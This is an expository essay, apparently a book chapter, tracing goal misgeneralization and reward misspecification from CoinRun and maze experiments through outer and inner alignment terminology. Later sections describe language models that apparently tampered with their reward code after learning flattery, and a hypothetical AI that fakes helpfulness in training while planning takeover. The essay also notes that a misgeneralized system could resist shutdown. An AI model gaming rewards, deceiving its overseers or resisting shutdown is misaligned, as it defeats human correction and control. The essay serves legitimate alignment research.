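Agents playing hide-and-seek also took a long time to find an exploit. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), two teams played in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to use these objects after about 25 million rounds, and the seekers learned to climb into shelters with ramps after another 75 million. After 380 million rounds in all, the seekers started taking boxes to ramps that the hiders had locked in place. They then climbed onto a box and "surfed" it to the shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching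 the ground. Part of the delay may be because surfing was of little use until the hiders had learned to lock the ramps.

The reply could be narrowed to the claim that an agent takes the easiest route to the highest score. That would cover the merging cars, but anyone making the claim would have to concede that the score had ruled out honest merging before ease mattered. The score doesn't rule out either option when a network can use the shape or the position of a star.

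The difference affects what developers should try. When an agent settles for an easy exploit that earns less reward than the intended behaviour, developers can make the intended behaviour easier to learn, as Popov and colleagues did with their starting positions. This would not have helped with the merging cars, because the small networks could already merge. In that case, developers have to change the reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training an agent against a set of plausible rewards instead of a single one. If the set for the motorway included both average speed and travel time, leaving a car on the slip road would score badly on at least one of them.

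## CoinRun: a correct reward and an unintended goal

The boat scored higher by circling than by racing, so its reward was wrong. Langosco and colleagues looked for cases where the reward is right but the agent still learns to do something else. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

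### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, which were too varied for it to succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. But in every level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

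The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally went past the coin and on to the end of the level.

In training, the agent earned exactly the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end. When it later failed by running past the coin, it correctly earned nothing. Langosco and colleagues treat this as the difference from a misspecified reward, which gives the unwanted behaviour a high score.

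An agent that only runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that, so the coin may have influenced it a little. In a replication at DeepMind, Shah and colleagues found almost no difference in reward between visible and invisible coins.

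*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) used a different baseline, a program that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right. Over 50,000 test levels, the trained agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for the baseline. The researchers think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters could explain the gap. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the end wall indefinitely, with the coin just behind it.

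Two groups largely fixed the problem by making a small change to the training levels while keeping the reward the same. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, and their agent then found coins anywhere.

Armstrong and colleagues tried another repair, using their company's proprietary method. It compared unlabelled pictures from 50 new levels with pictures from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then gave a single bit of feedback by choosing between two pictures. After more training with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Extra feedback can therefore also decide between two goals that fit the original feedback equally well, even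 when none of that feedback was wrong.

"Go right" was only one of the rules that fitted the training levels. The coin always lay beside a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall instead. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

The training method also used a critic, a second component that guides the policy's learning by estimating how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same reward.

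### A yellow gem and too many keys

Langosco and colleagues also tested which of two visible features, color or shape, an agent would follow. They trained the agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases in which the red line blocked the way to the gem). This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, and nothing in the training mazes showed whether they did.

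Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more mundane explanation for the apparent preference for colour over shape. They first noticed that the original set-up shrank each picture before passing it to the agent, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference and trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed.

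Most of these agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. The agent receives images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel could therefore find a green line too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the choice of channel was arbitrary and that retraining with another seed could change it. How well the fifty ImageNet networks handled pixelation similarly depended on chance.

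In CoinRun and in the maze with the gem, the unwanted rule matched the intended one perfectly during training, but in a third game, keys and chests, the match was imperfect. The agent had to collect keys to open chests, each chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were nearly always worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests.

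The agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn than opening chests because it gave the agent a goal to pursue more often.

An agent also learned an imperfect proxy in another maze. When the researchers always put a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An agent that always went to the exact corner would sometimes have missed the cheese in training, so it would have scored slightly worse than one that followed the intended rule of going to the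 cheese.

Such an agent can learn a mixture of goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares nearest the corner. In some mazes the network ignored the cheese and went to the corner, but the paper describes it as pursuing several goals, not just reaching the corner.

Shah and colleagues produced a similar near-tie in a game where an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. Shields protect the agent but earn no reward. An agent trained on games of 25 steps was rarely without monsters, and in longer games it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. Training on games of 100 steps fixed this.

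### Incompetence and the wrong goal

An agent that Shah and colleagues did not design to fail provides the clearest comparison between goal misgeneralization and a failure of capability. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order if the bot disappeared.

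Shah and colleagues changed the agent's situation in two ways:

- They turned the agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.
- They replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent navigated around the obstacles as well as ever and followed the anti-expert from one wrong sphere to the next.

The first is a capability failure and the second is goal misgeneralization, which led to a much lower reward. An agent that moves at random usually ends with a reward of about 0 or 1, whereas the agent that followed the bot accumulated a large negative reward. It also received its past rewards as input, so it had the information it needed to stop following. In training, however, following the bot had always been a good way to find the right order. The proposed fix is to train with a wider range of partners, including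 some unreliable ones.

The two groups define goal misgeneralization differently. For Langosco and colleagues, it occurs when an agent earns little reward in the new situation but still behaves in a goal-directed way. To decide whether behaviour is goal-directed, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent took:

- *p*_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if the agent is trying to reach some goal, averaged over many possible goals.
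- *p*_dev(τ) is the probability of the path if the agent is a "device" that responds to its immediate surroundings by a fixed rule, averaged over many such rules.

Behaviour counts as goal-directed if *p*_agt(τ) is larger than *p*_dev(τ) on average. The researchers tested this definition on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a probability above 99.9% of coming from an agent, compared with about 7% for a path that wandered at random until it crossed a memorised route. They admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

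Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a task if it already does the task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other task and not with the intended one.

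The flaw in the original gem experiment shows where the definitions could disagree. Suppose the shrunken picture had always hidden the red line. An agent that went efficiently to the gem would have met the first definition, because it would have been goal-directed but received no reward. Under the second definition, however, it would have lacked a capability, because no amount of tuning could teach it to find a line missing from its input.

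### Can a classifier have a goal?

Shah and colleagues' definition does not mention actions or rewards, and in an appendix they apply it to image classifiers. They suggest that a skin-cancer classifier misled by rulers had the goal of detecting rulers, and that the pneumonia network had the goal of detecting the hospital. The makers of a third classifier deliberately trained it on photographs in which every wolf was in snow. It called an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture and a husky if there was not, so on this reading its goal was to detect snow.

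This partly supports the single-cause view. If a classifier that detects snow and an agent that runs right are instances of the same failure, then shortcut learning is not limited to classifiers. Langosco and colleagues also see a resemblance, and describe both as competent behaviour that works in training and fails elsewhere. But the boat's failure is of a different kind, because its feedback rewarded the unwanted behaviour. The distinction is then between two kinds of agent failure rather than between agents and classifiers.

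It is more doubtful whether the word "goal" adds anything. "Detect snow" accurately describes the wolf classifier but only restates its rule, and any consistent rule for labelling pictures could count as a goal in this sense. Shah and colleagues do, however, require the goal to be a non-trivial task that the model performs almost perfectly, and the pneumonia network seems to fail that requirement. A network that only detected the hospital could not have distinguished between Mount Sinai patients. The real network did much better than chance on those patients, so it was also using something else in the images.

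That network is also an awkward example because recognising the hospital improved its training score, whereas in CoinRun the intended and unintended goals scored equally well in training. Shah and colleagues still include it because its labels were correct.

Knowing an agent's goal can let us predict more than restating a rule does. If we know an agent is trying to reach the right-hand end, we can predict where it will finish in a level it has never seen, even though it will need new jumps to get there. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far such predictions go. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then let each agent choose between two objects in 276 pairings.

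Nothing in the training required these choices to be consistent. Yet the researchers could use some of an agent's choices to give each object a single score for that agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairings. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what the result with the yellow gem had suggested.

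*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a stricter test of intention. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be equally good once that outcome was guaranteed under it. For example, someone who waters plants intends them to grow if not watering them would be just as good when the plants were certain to grow anyway. This requires that the agent can influence the outcome and that the outcome matters to its reward.

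A CoinRun agent can influence whether it reaches the end of the level, so we can ask what it would do if someone guaranteed that result. A classifier can't influence whether a photograph contains snow. Its goal could at most be to give an answer that matches the label, which is what its designers wanted. By this standard, "detect snow" describes how the classifier reaches its answer rather than a goal.

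The contrast between classifiers and agents is not sharp, since agents' goals are often inconsistent too. The CoinRun policy and its critic treated the wall differently, and the maze network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) usefully distinguishes goal misgeneralization, which concerns shortcut reward functions, from shortcut learning, which concerns shortcut policies. Ambiguity in correct feedback can lead both classifiers and agents astray, but an agent can then take many skilled actions in a row toward the wrong goal.

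### When agents learn the intended goal

Recent experiments show in more detail which goal an agent learns when several earn the same reward. Brown and Young found that a preference learned in a first stage of training often survived a second stage with a different target. They explain this with a simple model in which an agent's value for an object is the sum of its values for the object's features, and training raises the values of the current target's features until their sum is high enough.

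Suppose that sum has to reach 10 and that all features are equally easy to learn. The numbers here are invented.

| Training | Value of red | Value of ring | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Red ring only | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

After training on the red ring, red is already worth 5, so only 5 of the red cross's value is left to learn, and this is split equally between red and cross. The agent ends up valuing crosses half as much as it would have without the first stage. It would now choose a blue ring over a blue cross, even though its latest training rewarded only the cross. In Brown and Young's agents, too, the familiar feature grew stronger and limited how much they learned about the new one. Their full model, which also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, was fitted only to agents with one stage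 of training but predicted the preferences of agents with two. All their agents used one type of network and one training algorithm, so other systems may not follow the pattern.

The length of training also affects which goal an agent learns, at least when the intended goal earns slightly more reward. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent to find cheese on a small grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of games and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left at random. Next it headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it could on the way. It went directly to the cheese only in the last stage.

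Each change came suddenly, and each brought a drop in regret, which is the gap between the reward an agent earns and the most it could earn. It also brought a rise in complexity, which the researchers measure by how precisely the network's numbers must be set to produce the behaviour. For an idealised learner, they show that a simple policy with more regret can win at first and then lose to a more complex policy with less. Leaving out smaller terms, the change comes after *n* games, where

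*n* / ln *n* = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret).

If the difference in complexity is 20 and going to the corner lowers average reward by 0.1, the change comes after about 1,460 games. If it lowers average reward by only 0.01, because the cheese is rarely outside the corner, the change takes about 19,800 games. With an exact tie, as in CoinRun, the difference in regret is zero and the change never comes. The theory gives "least effort" a measurable meaning for agents and explains why an imperfect proxy can last so long, but it is still unclear how closely ordinary training follows this idealised learner.

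The share of training levels that must separate the intended goal from the unintended one varies by game. In CoinRun, 2% was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that in their version of the cheese maze, and in keys and chests, agents trained on random levels kept the unintended goal until the share reached about 10%. In a third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough.

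They then tried to make better use of rare levels. Suppose that reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and that the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels.

| Rule | Cheese in corner | Cheese elsewhere | Training average | Greatest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The corner rule's average is almost perfect, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce it, even though it does as badly as possible on its worst level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore used an adversary, a program that looks for levels on which the agent has high regret and trains the agent on them. They prove that an agent within some small margin of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within that margin of the best reward on any mixture of the available levels.

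In practice, all the regret-based methods learned to find the cheese when only 1% of levels were informative. The strongest version could edit levels and calculate regret exactly, and it succeeded in all three games even when 1 level in 100,000 was informative. Without exact calculations, the adversary has to estimate the best possible reward from what the agent has already achieved. With these estimates, the level-editing method did worse than training on random levels in keys and chests, where an agent seldom does well by luck on a level with few chests. If no informative level ever appears, the adversary can't select one unless its edits can create it.

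The method also assumes that the reward is reliable on the unusual levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in such cases. An adversary searching for regret would not have helped the boat, because it would have measured regret in points and so would have given a boat that raced properly more training.

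## How the distinction became outer alignment and goal misgeneralization

The boat's reward was wrong, while the CoinRun agent's reward was right but consistent with more than one goal. Researchers had distinguished these two problems several years before Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents. Each group that adopted the distinction changed it, and some kinds of failure moved from one category to the other.

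### Wrong objectives and poor data

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts machine learning accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) calls the paper the classic statement of the modern AI safety problem.

| What went wrong | What the robot might do |
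|---|---|
| The designer wrote down the wrong objective | Switch off its vision, because it earns reward for seeing no mess |
| The designer can judge results correctly, but not often enough | Throw away a lost phone as if it were a sweet wrapper |
| The objective is right, but the training data are poor or the model is too simple | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office |

Amodei and colleagues count an objective as wrong if maximising it leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The boat's points are a wrong objective by this definition, since a perfect learner would still circle the lagoon.

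The second row can fall under either underdetermined generalization or a misspecified objective. If people rarely judge the robot's work, it has to extrapolate from a few examples, and several rules may fit them. But if the designers supplement those judgments with an easy-to-check signal, such as whether any dirt is visible, the robot has a proxy it can exploit. Amodei and colleagues warn that such signals make reward hacking worse.

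The third row is also broader than goal misgeneralization. It mainly concerns systems that are confidently wrong about their situation, such as an agent that overloads a power grid because it mistakenly concludes that a region is short of electricity. That agent would have behaved correctly if its beliefs had been accurate. In goal misgeneralization, an agent can run past a coin without being mistaken about anything in the level.

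Amodei and colleagues describe a change in conditions between training and use with two distributions, *p*₀ for training and *p*\* for use. If the right answer to each input *x* stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes, developers can weight each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). Suppose the coin in CoinRun is in a random place in every level the agent will face, but in only 2% of its training levels. Each training level with a randomly placed coin should then count 50 times as much. If there are no such training levels, as was the case for the original CoinRun agent, *p*₀(*x*) is zero for the levels the agent will face, and developers have no examples of them to reweight.

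A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reduced the groups to two. The researchers built small game worlds in which the agent received a reward but never saw a separate performance function, which measured what the designers wanted. They called a problem a specification problem if the reward and performance functions differed, and a robustness problem if they matched. They classed reward gaming as a specification problem and distributional shift as a robustness problem.

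### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

Comparing the reward with the designers' wishes can expose the boat's problem but not CoinRun's, where the two agree. For that, one also has to describe what the trained agent does. In 2018, Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a scheme that includes this third element. Shah and colleagues summarise it as three objectives:

- The ideal objective, or "wishes", describes the good behaviour the designers have in mind.
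- The design objective, or "blueprint", is the one they actually use to build the system.
- The revealed objective, or "behaviour", is the one that best describes what happens.

| | Ideal | Design | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Finish quickly | Score points | Score points |
| CoinRun | Get the coin | Get the coin | Reach the right-hand end |

The boat's failure is a gap between the first two columns, and the CoinRun agent's is a gap between the last two. Shah and colleagues called these gaps outer and inner misalignment in 2022, but Ortega's group was writing before anyone had published definitions of those terms.

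The organisers of the 2019 ICLR workshop *Safe Machine Learning* borrowed the scheme's broader division of safety into specification, robustness and assurance (monitoring and controlling a system in operation), and listed reward hacking under specification. Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021) explains misspecification using three levels very similar to the scheme's: the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does.

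Shah and colleagues add the qualification that a system's goals depend on the setting it is in, so it has no single revealed objective. On its training levels, the CoinRun agent's behaviour was consistent both with getting the coin and with reaching the end of the level. Only its behaviour on the new levels ruled out getting the coin as its goal.

### Systems that search for ways to meet a goal

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) began with a narrower worry, that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer. By this they meant a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, taking "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and the training algorithm that produced it the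 base optimizer.

There are then two objectives to keep apart. Training selects networks by the base objective, while a mesa-optimizer selects its own actions by a mesa-objective that no programmer wrote. Hubinger and colleagues defined the two alignment problems accordingly:

- Outer alignment means closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective.
- Inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

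Hubinger and colleagues draw an analogy to evolution, which selected people for genetic fitness but produced brains with other goals, so that some people decide not to have children. They do not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny. A more useful example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a case where capabilities generalize but the objective does not, and experiments in the game CoinRun later produced a working example.

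Hubinger and colleagues present inner misalignment as one kind of "reward-result gap", a term DeepMind researchers had introduced in 2018 for the difference between the reward a system is trained on and the reward its behaviour suggests it is pursuing. They added a particular cause, a search inside the trained network for ways to meet a different objective. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the general worry to 2016. They also list "inner alignment" among the terms in a source they date to 2018, so the phrase may slightly predate the paper that defined it.

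The 2019 definition of inner alignment covers only systems that search, which matters for the comparison with shortcut learning. Whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal workings, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are generally not optimizers either, so under this definition a network that recognises cows by the grass does not have an inner alignment problem. The CoinRun agent might have one, but nobody could tell from its behaviour alone.

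### Capabilities and objectives as two axes

Two months later, Mikulik (2019), who had worked on the same paper, described the problem more in terms of behaviour. Researchers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, how well a system keeps performing when conditions change. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik proposed two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". A system whose capabilities fail in a new situation breaks, whereas one that keeps its capabilities but loses its objective will competently do the wrong thing, which could include resisting shutdown.

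More robustness therefore isn't always better, because if a system is going to pursue the wrong objective, its designers may prefer it to become confused. Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure either axis. One reader suggested inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in new conditions, then counting the steps needed to train a fresh system to do as well as the original on that reward. A large number would indicate that the original system had kept much of its capability.

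Other readers disagreed about how to categorize the failure of an image classifier that misidentifies an adversarially altered picture of a panda. One considered it purely a failure of capability, because a classifier contains no mesa-optimizer. Another asked why it was not a failure of objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. A third thought it might be neither, since the loss function itself rewards the use of fragile features. On that view, the fault lies in the training objective, which makes the panda case more like the boat case. The new terms did not settle whether adversarial examples are failures of capability or of objective.

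By 2020, some researchers were using "inner alignment" for any system that competently pursued the wrong objective, and others only for mesa-optimizers. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, kept the narrow meaning and used "objective robustness" for the broader one. The definitions fit together in a diagram whose arrows are implications:

1. Inner alignment → objective robustness, for a mesa-optimizer.
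2. Outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment.
3. Intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment.

An agent is objective robust if the goal its behaviour suggests matches the objective it was trained on, and capability robust if it pursues that apparent goal well even in new conditions. It is intent aligned if it would do nothing people judge bad or dangerous when pursuing its apparent goal perfectly, and impact aligned if it does nothing they judge bad or dangerous in practice. The implications between these kinds of alignment and robustness hold in only one direction. Objective robustness doesn't require inner alignment, for example, because an agent without any internal search can be objective robust even though the question of inner alignment doesn't arise for it.

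In these terms, the CoinRun agent had an outer-aligned reward and fairly robust capabilities, but it lacked objective robustness. The boat's reward was not outer-aligned, so an agent that perfectly adopted its training objective would still have misbehaved.

Hubinger calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" is intent aligned. Amodei and colleagues used very similar wording four years earlier, but that does not prove that Hubinger took the test from them.

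Rohin Shah, later first author of DeepMind's paper on goal misgeneralization, favoured a less demanding version, in which an outer-aligned objective only has to encourage the right behaviour on the training distribution. The scores it would give elsewhere have no effect on the model that training produces. The remaining problem is ensuring that the model behaves acceptably on every other input. Shah's version is closer to the score question, which also concerns only the situations met in training.

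### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Both axes depend on identifying the goal that a system's behaviour reveals. Hubinger's definitions rely on perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's actions to the reward it seems to be pursuing. This is difficult because it requires deciding which actions were mistakes.

The agent that got stuck near the top of the map when researchers turned its view upside down seemed to show a clear failure of capability. But if a method for inferring the agent's goal assumes that every action serves that goal, it will infer that the agent wanted to be near the top of the map. The agent then looks perfectly capable, and the failure counts as one of objective instead. A method that allows for mistakes avoids this conclusion, but someone has to specify what counts as a mistake.

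In the discussion of *2-D Robustness*, one reader accepted this problem in principle but thought researchers could usually handle it in practice, because they have more evidence than behaviour in one setting and can retrain a model slightly to see whether it has an ability it was not using. Shah and colleagues later built a similar test into their definition of capability.

A critic of Hubinger's post raised a harder case, in which a well-meaning AI researcher unwittingly builds a dangerous system, with catastrophic results. By the third implication, the researcher must lack capability robustness, but the critic could not see in what sense that was true.

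### From objective robustness to goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues first released their CoinRun experiments in 2021 under the title *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The original abstract, preserved in a notice for Oregon State University's Alignment Reading Group, describes agents that keep their capabilities in new conditions but pursue "the wrong objective". The published abstract has almost the same sentence but replaces "objective" with "goal" and "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization".

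Shah proposed the name "goal misgeneralization". Langosco and colleagues adopted it partly to avoid having two names for one phenomenon, and partly so that nobody would mistake the problem for a badly specified reward. The old name could cause that confusion because "objective" could mean either the reward the designers wrote or the goal the agent learned. The group also preferred a term that emphasised the connection with out-of-distribution generalization and did not depend on any notion of optimization.

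This reversed the relationship between the concepts. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues started with networks that search and asked how their objectives might go wrong. In 2022, Shah and colleagues treated misaligned mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization, which can also happen without search. They also reported that people often call problems due to underspecification "inner" alignment problems, in the broad sense that Hubinger had tried to retire, so anyone reading about inner alignment today has to check which meaning the writer intends.

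### Where shortcut research came in

Hubinger and Mikulik cannot have taken the distinction in their 2019 papers from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, which appeared in April 2020, or from the work of D'Amour and colleagues on underspecification, which came later that year. The agent that follows red objects resembles the network that tells stars from moons by position, because in both cases two rules fit the training data perfectly. But this resemblance is not evidence of borrowing, since both groups could draw on older research about distributional shift, which Amodei and colleagues had already included in their list.

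Langosco and colleagues make the link explicit in their work on CoinRun. They suggest that an agent will learn a proxy only if training is varied enough to teach it real skills and the proxy correlates with the intended objective during training. They give two reasons why the agent might then prefer the proxy. The first is that the proxy may use simpler features or ones that suit the model's inductive bias, for which they cite Geirhos and colleagues' paper on shortcuts, among other work. The second, which comes from earlier research on reward design, is that an agent can pursue a proxy such as keys more often than the real goal.

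They also cite Geirhos and colleagues on shortcuts, Beery and colleagues on spurious correlations, and D'Amour and colleagues on underspecification. They apply underspecification to their own games, saying that the training levels did not fully specify how reward depended on the situation, so an agent whose inductive bias did not match the designers' intentions was bound to misgeneralize. One remedy they suggest is to train a model to rely on features that predict the answer in every environment, an idea that also comes from research on ordinary predictors.

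Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a subproblem of robustness, whether described as distributional shift, underspecification or spurious correlations. They cite Amodei and colleagues on distributional shift and D'Amour and colleagues on underspecification.

These citations show that alignment researchers used shortcut research to explain goal misgeneralization, but not that shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization are the same. They also omit that Geirhos and colleagues had originally counted reward hacking as shortcut learning too. Langosco and colleagues adopted the explanation of why models come to rely on easy features but treated reward misspecification as a separate problem, a distinction Geirhos and colleagues had not made. Shortcut learning thus entered the alignment literature only as an explanation of goal misgeneralization.

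Langosco and colleagues recognise that the two problems can look alike, because a designer may choose a proxy reward that works in training and fails only afterwards. If the CoinRun agent had earned its 10 points for reaching the end wall instead of the coin, its training would have been almost identical, and it would probably have run past the coin in the same way.

Their paper also connects goal misgeneralization to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning. An observer may be unable to tell which of several rewards an agent is pursuing, because all of them would produce the same behaviour in the situations observed. The CoinRun agent's training rewards are ambiguous in the same way.

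### Two sources of misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from very capable AI systems. It names specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as the two possible sources of misalignment. Specification gaming comes from a flawed specification, which may be a reward function or the training data, and goal misgeneralization comes from a specification that fits several goals.

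Their main training proposals correspond to the two answers to the repair question. "Amplified oversight" improves the feedback by using AI systems to help people judge outputs they could not judge alone. "Robust training" trains a system on a broader range of inputs to catch bad behaviour that the original range would not have revealed.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues allow that a single case can involve both specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. They give the example of language models that had opportunities for minor gaming in training, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward. The training rewarded the flattery, but the models generalized from flattery to tampering. The researchers considered specification gaming very common. They put the likelihood of goal misgeneralization producing harmful long-term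 goals anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and in 2025 they had not yet seen it happen.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also from 2025, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses a similar pair, "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralization", and connects them with outer and inner alignment. But it says that misspecification is often due to under-specification, which Google DeepMind treats as the mark of goal misgeneralization. The two groups seem to use "under-specification" differently. Bengio and colleagues mean a goal stated too loosely, like King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, while Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind mean training data that fit more than one goal. A loosely stated goal can lead designers to write a bad reward, whereas data that fit several goals can lead a system to learn the wrong one even when every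 reward is correct.

Reward tampering has also moved between the categories. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed it under reward hacking, which put it among the wrong objectives. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a kind of goal misgeneralization. They compare the AI to a bear cub that learns to do tricks for fish and, once grown, realises that it can take the fish from its trainer's hands. Throughout training, the goals "do what people ask" and "get the reward by any means" had led to the same behaviour.

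Both classifications can be reasonable, because the answer depends on whether the agent could tamper with its reward during training. If it could, tampering would score higher than honest work, so the training objective would favour the wrong behaviour. If it couldn't, the two goals would score equally in training, and the difference would appear only when the agent gained access to the computer that stores its rewards.

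## The pull-request quiz: can every failure be assigned to one side?

Researchers who classify reward tampering differently could in principle settle their disagreement by checking whether the agent could tamper with its reward during training. But alignment researchers also gave inconsistent answers to a quiz Rohin Shah published in January 2023, even though it gave everyone the same facts.

### One story told twice

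In the quiz, an AI writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. People tell the AI what they want, and human programmers check its code. If the code is useful, they merge it and the AI gets a reward. During training, the programmers judge every pull request correctly. Once in use, the AI builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

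Shah also told a longer version of the story, in which the AI had noticed that it was in training. It wrote useful code to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah gave both versions to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. Most called the short version an outer alignment failure, and almost all called the longer version an inner alignment failure. But the longer version only adds information to the short one, so anyone who is sure that the longer version is an inner failure should call the short version either inner or ambiguous.

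The answers would be consistent if people thought the secret plan unlikely when they heard only the short version. One reader reported reasoning roughly like this, but Shah expected most researchers to find such a plan fairly likely. He suspected people were responding to how he told the story, since describing the training process makes a failure sound like an outer one and describing the model's thinking makes it sound like an inner one.

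The survey was small and informal, and people quickly changed their minds once they discussed it. But the failures are hard to sort even after careful thought. Each of the three methods Shah considered requires a choice that the facts of the story don't settle.

### What would the reward have been?

One way is to use the scheme of wishes, blueprint and behaviour, which places outer failures between the first two and inner failures between the last two. The pull-request AI's blueprint could be either of these:

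| What the reward was for | Rewarded in training | Rewarded on the farm | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that a programmer judges useful | Useful code | Nothing | Inner |
| Code that a programmer merges | Useful code | Useless code | Outer |

In training, the programmers merged exactly the code they judged useful, so the training records fit both descriptions. Choosing between them requires deciding what reward the AI would have received on the farm, where nobody was training it.

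CoinRun avoids this problem because its reward is a short program that gives 10 points for reaching the coin, wherever it is. In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Richard Ngo starts with a similar test, which applies the original reward function to the system's behaviour in the new environment. Ngo warns that the test becomes unclear when the new environment is very different, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward to it, even if the reward comes from human judges.

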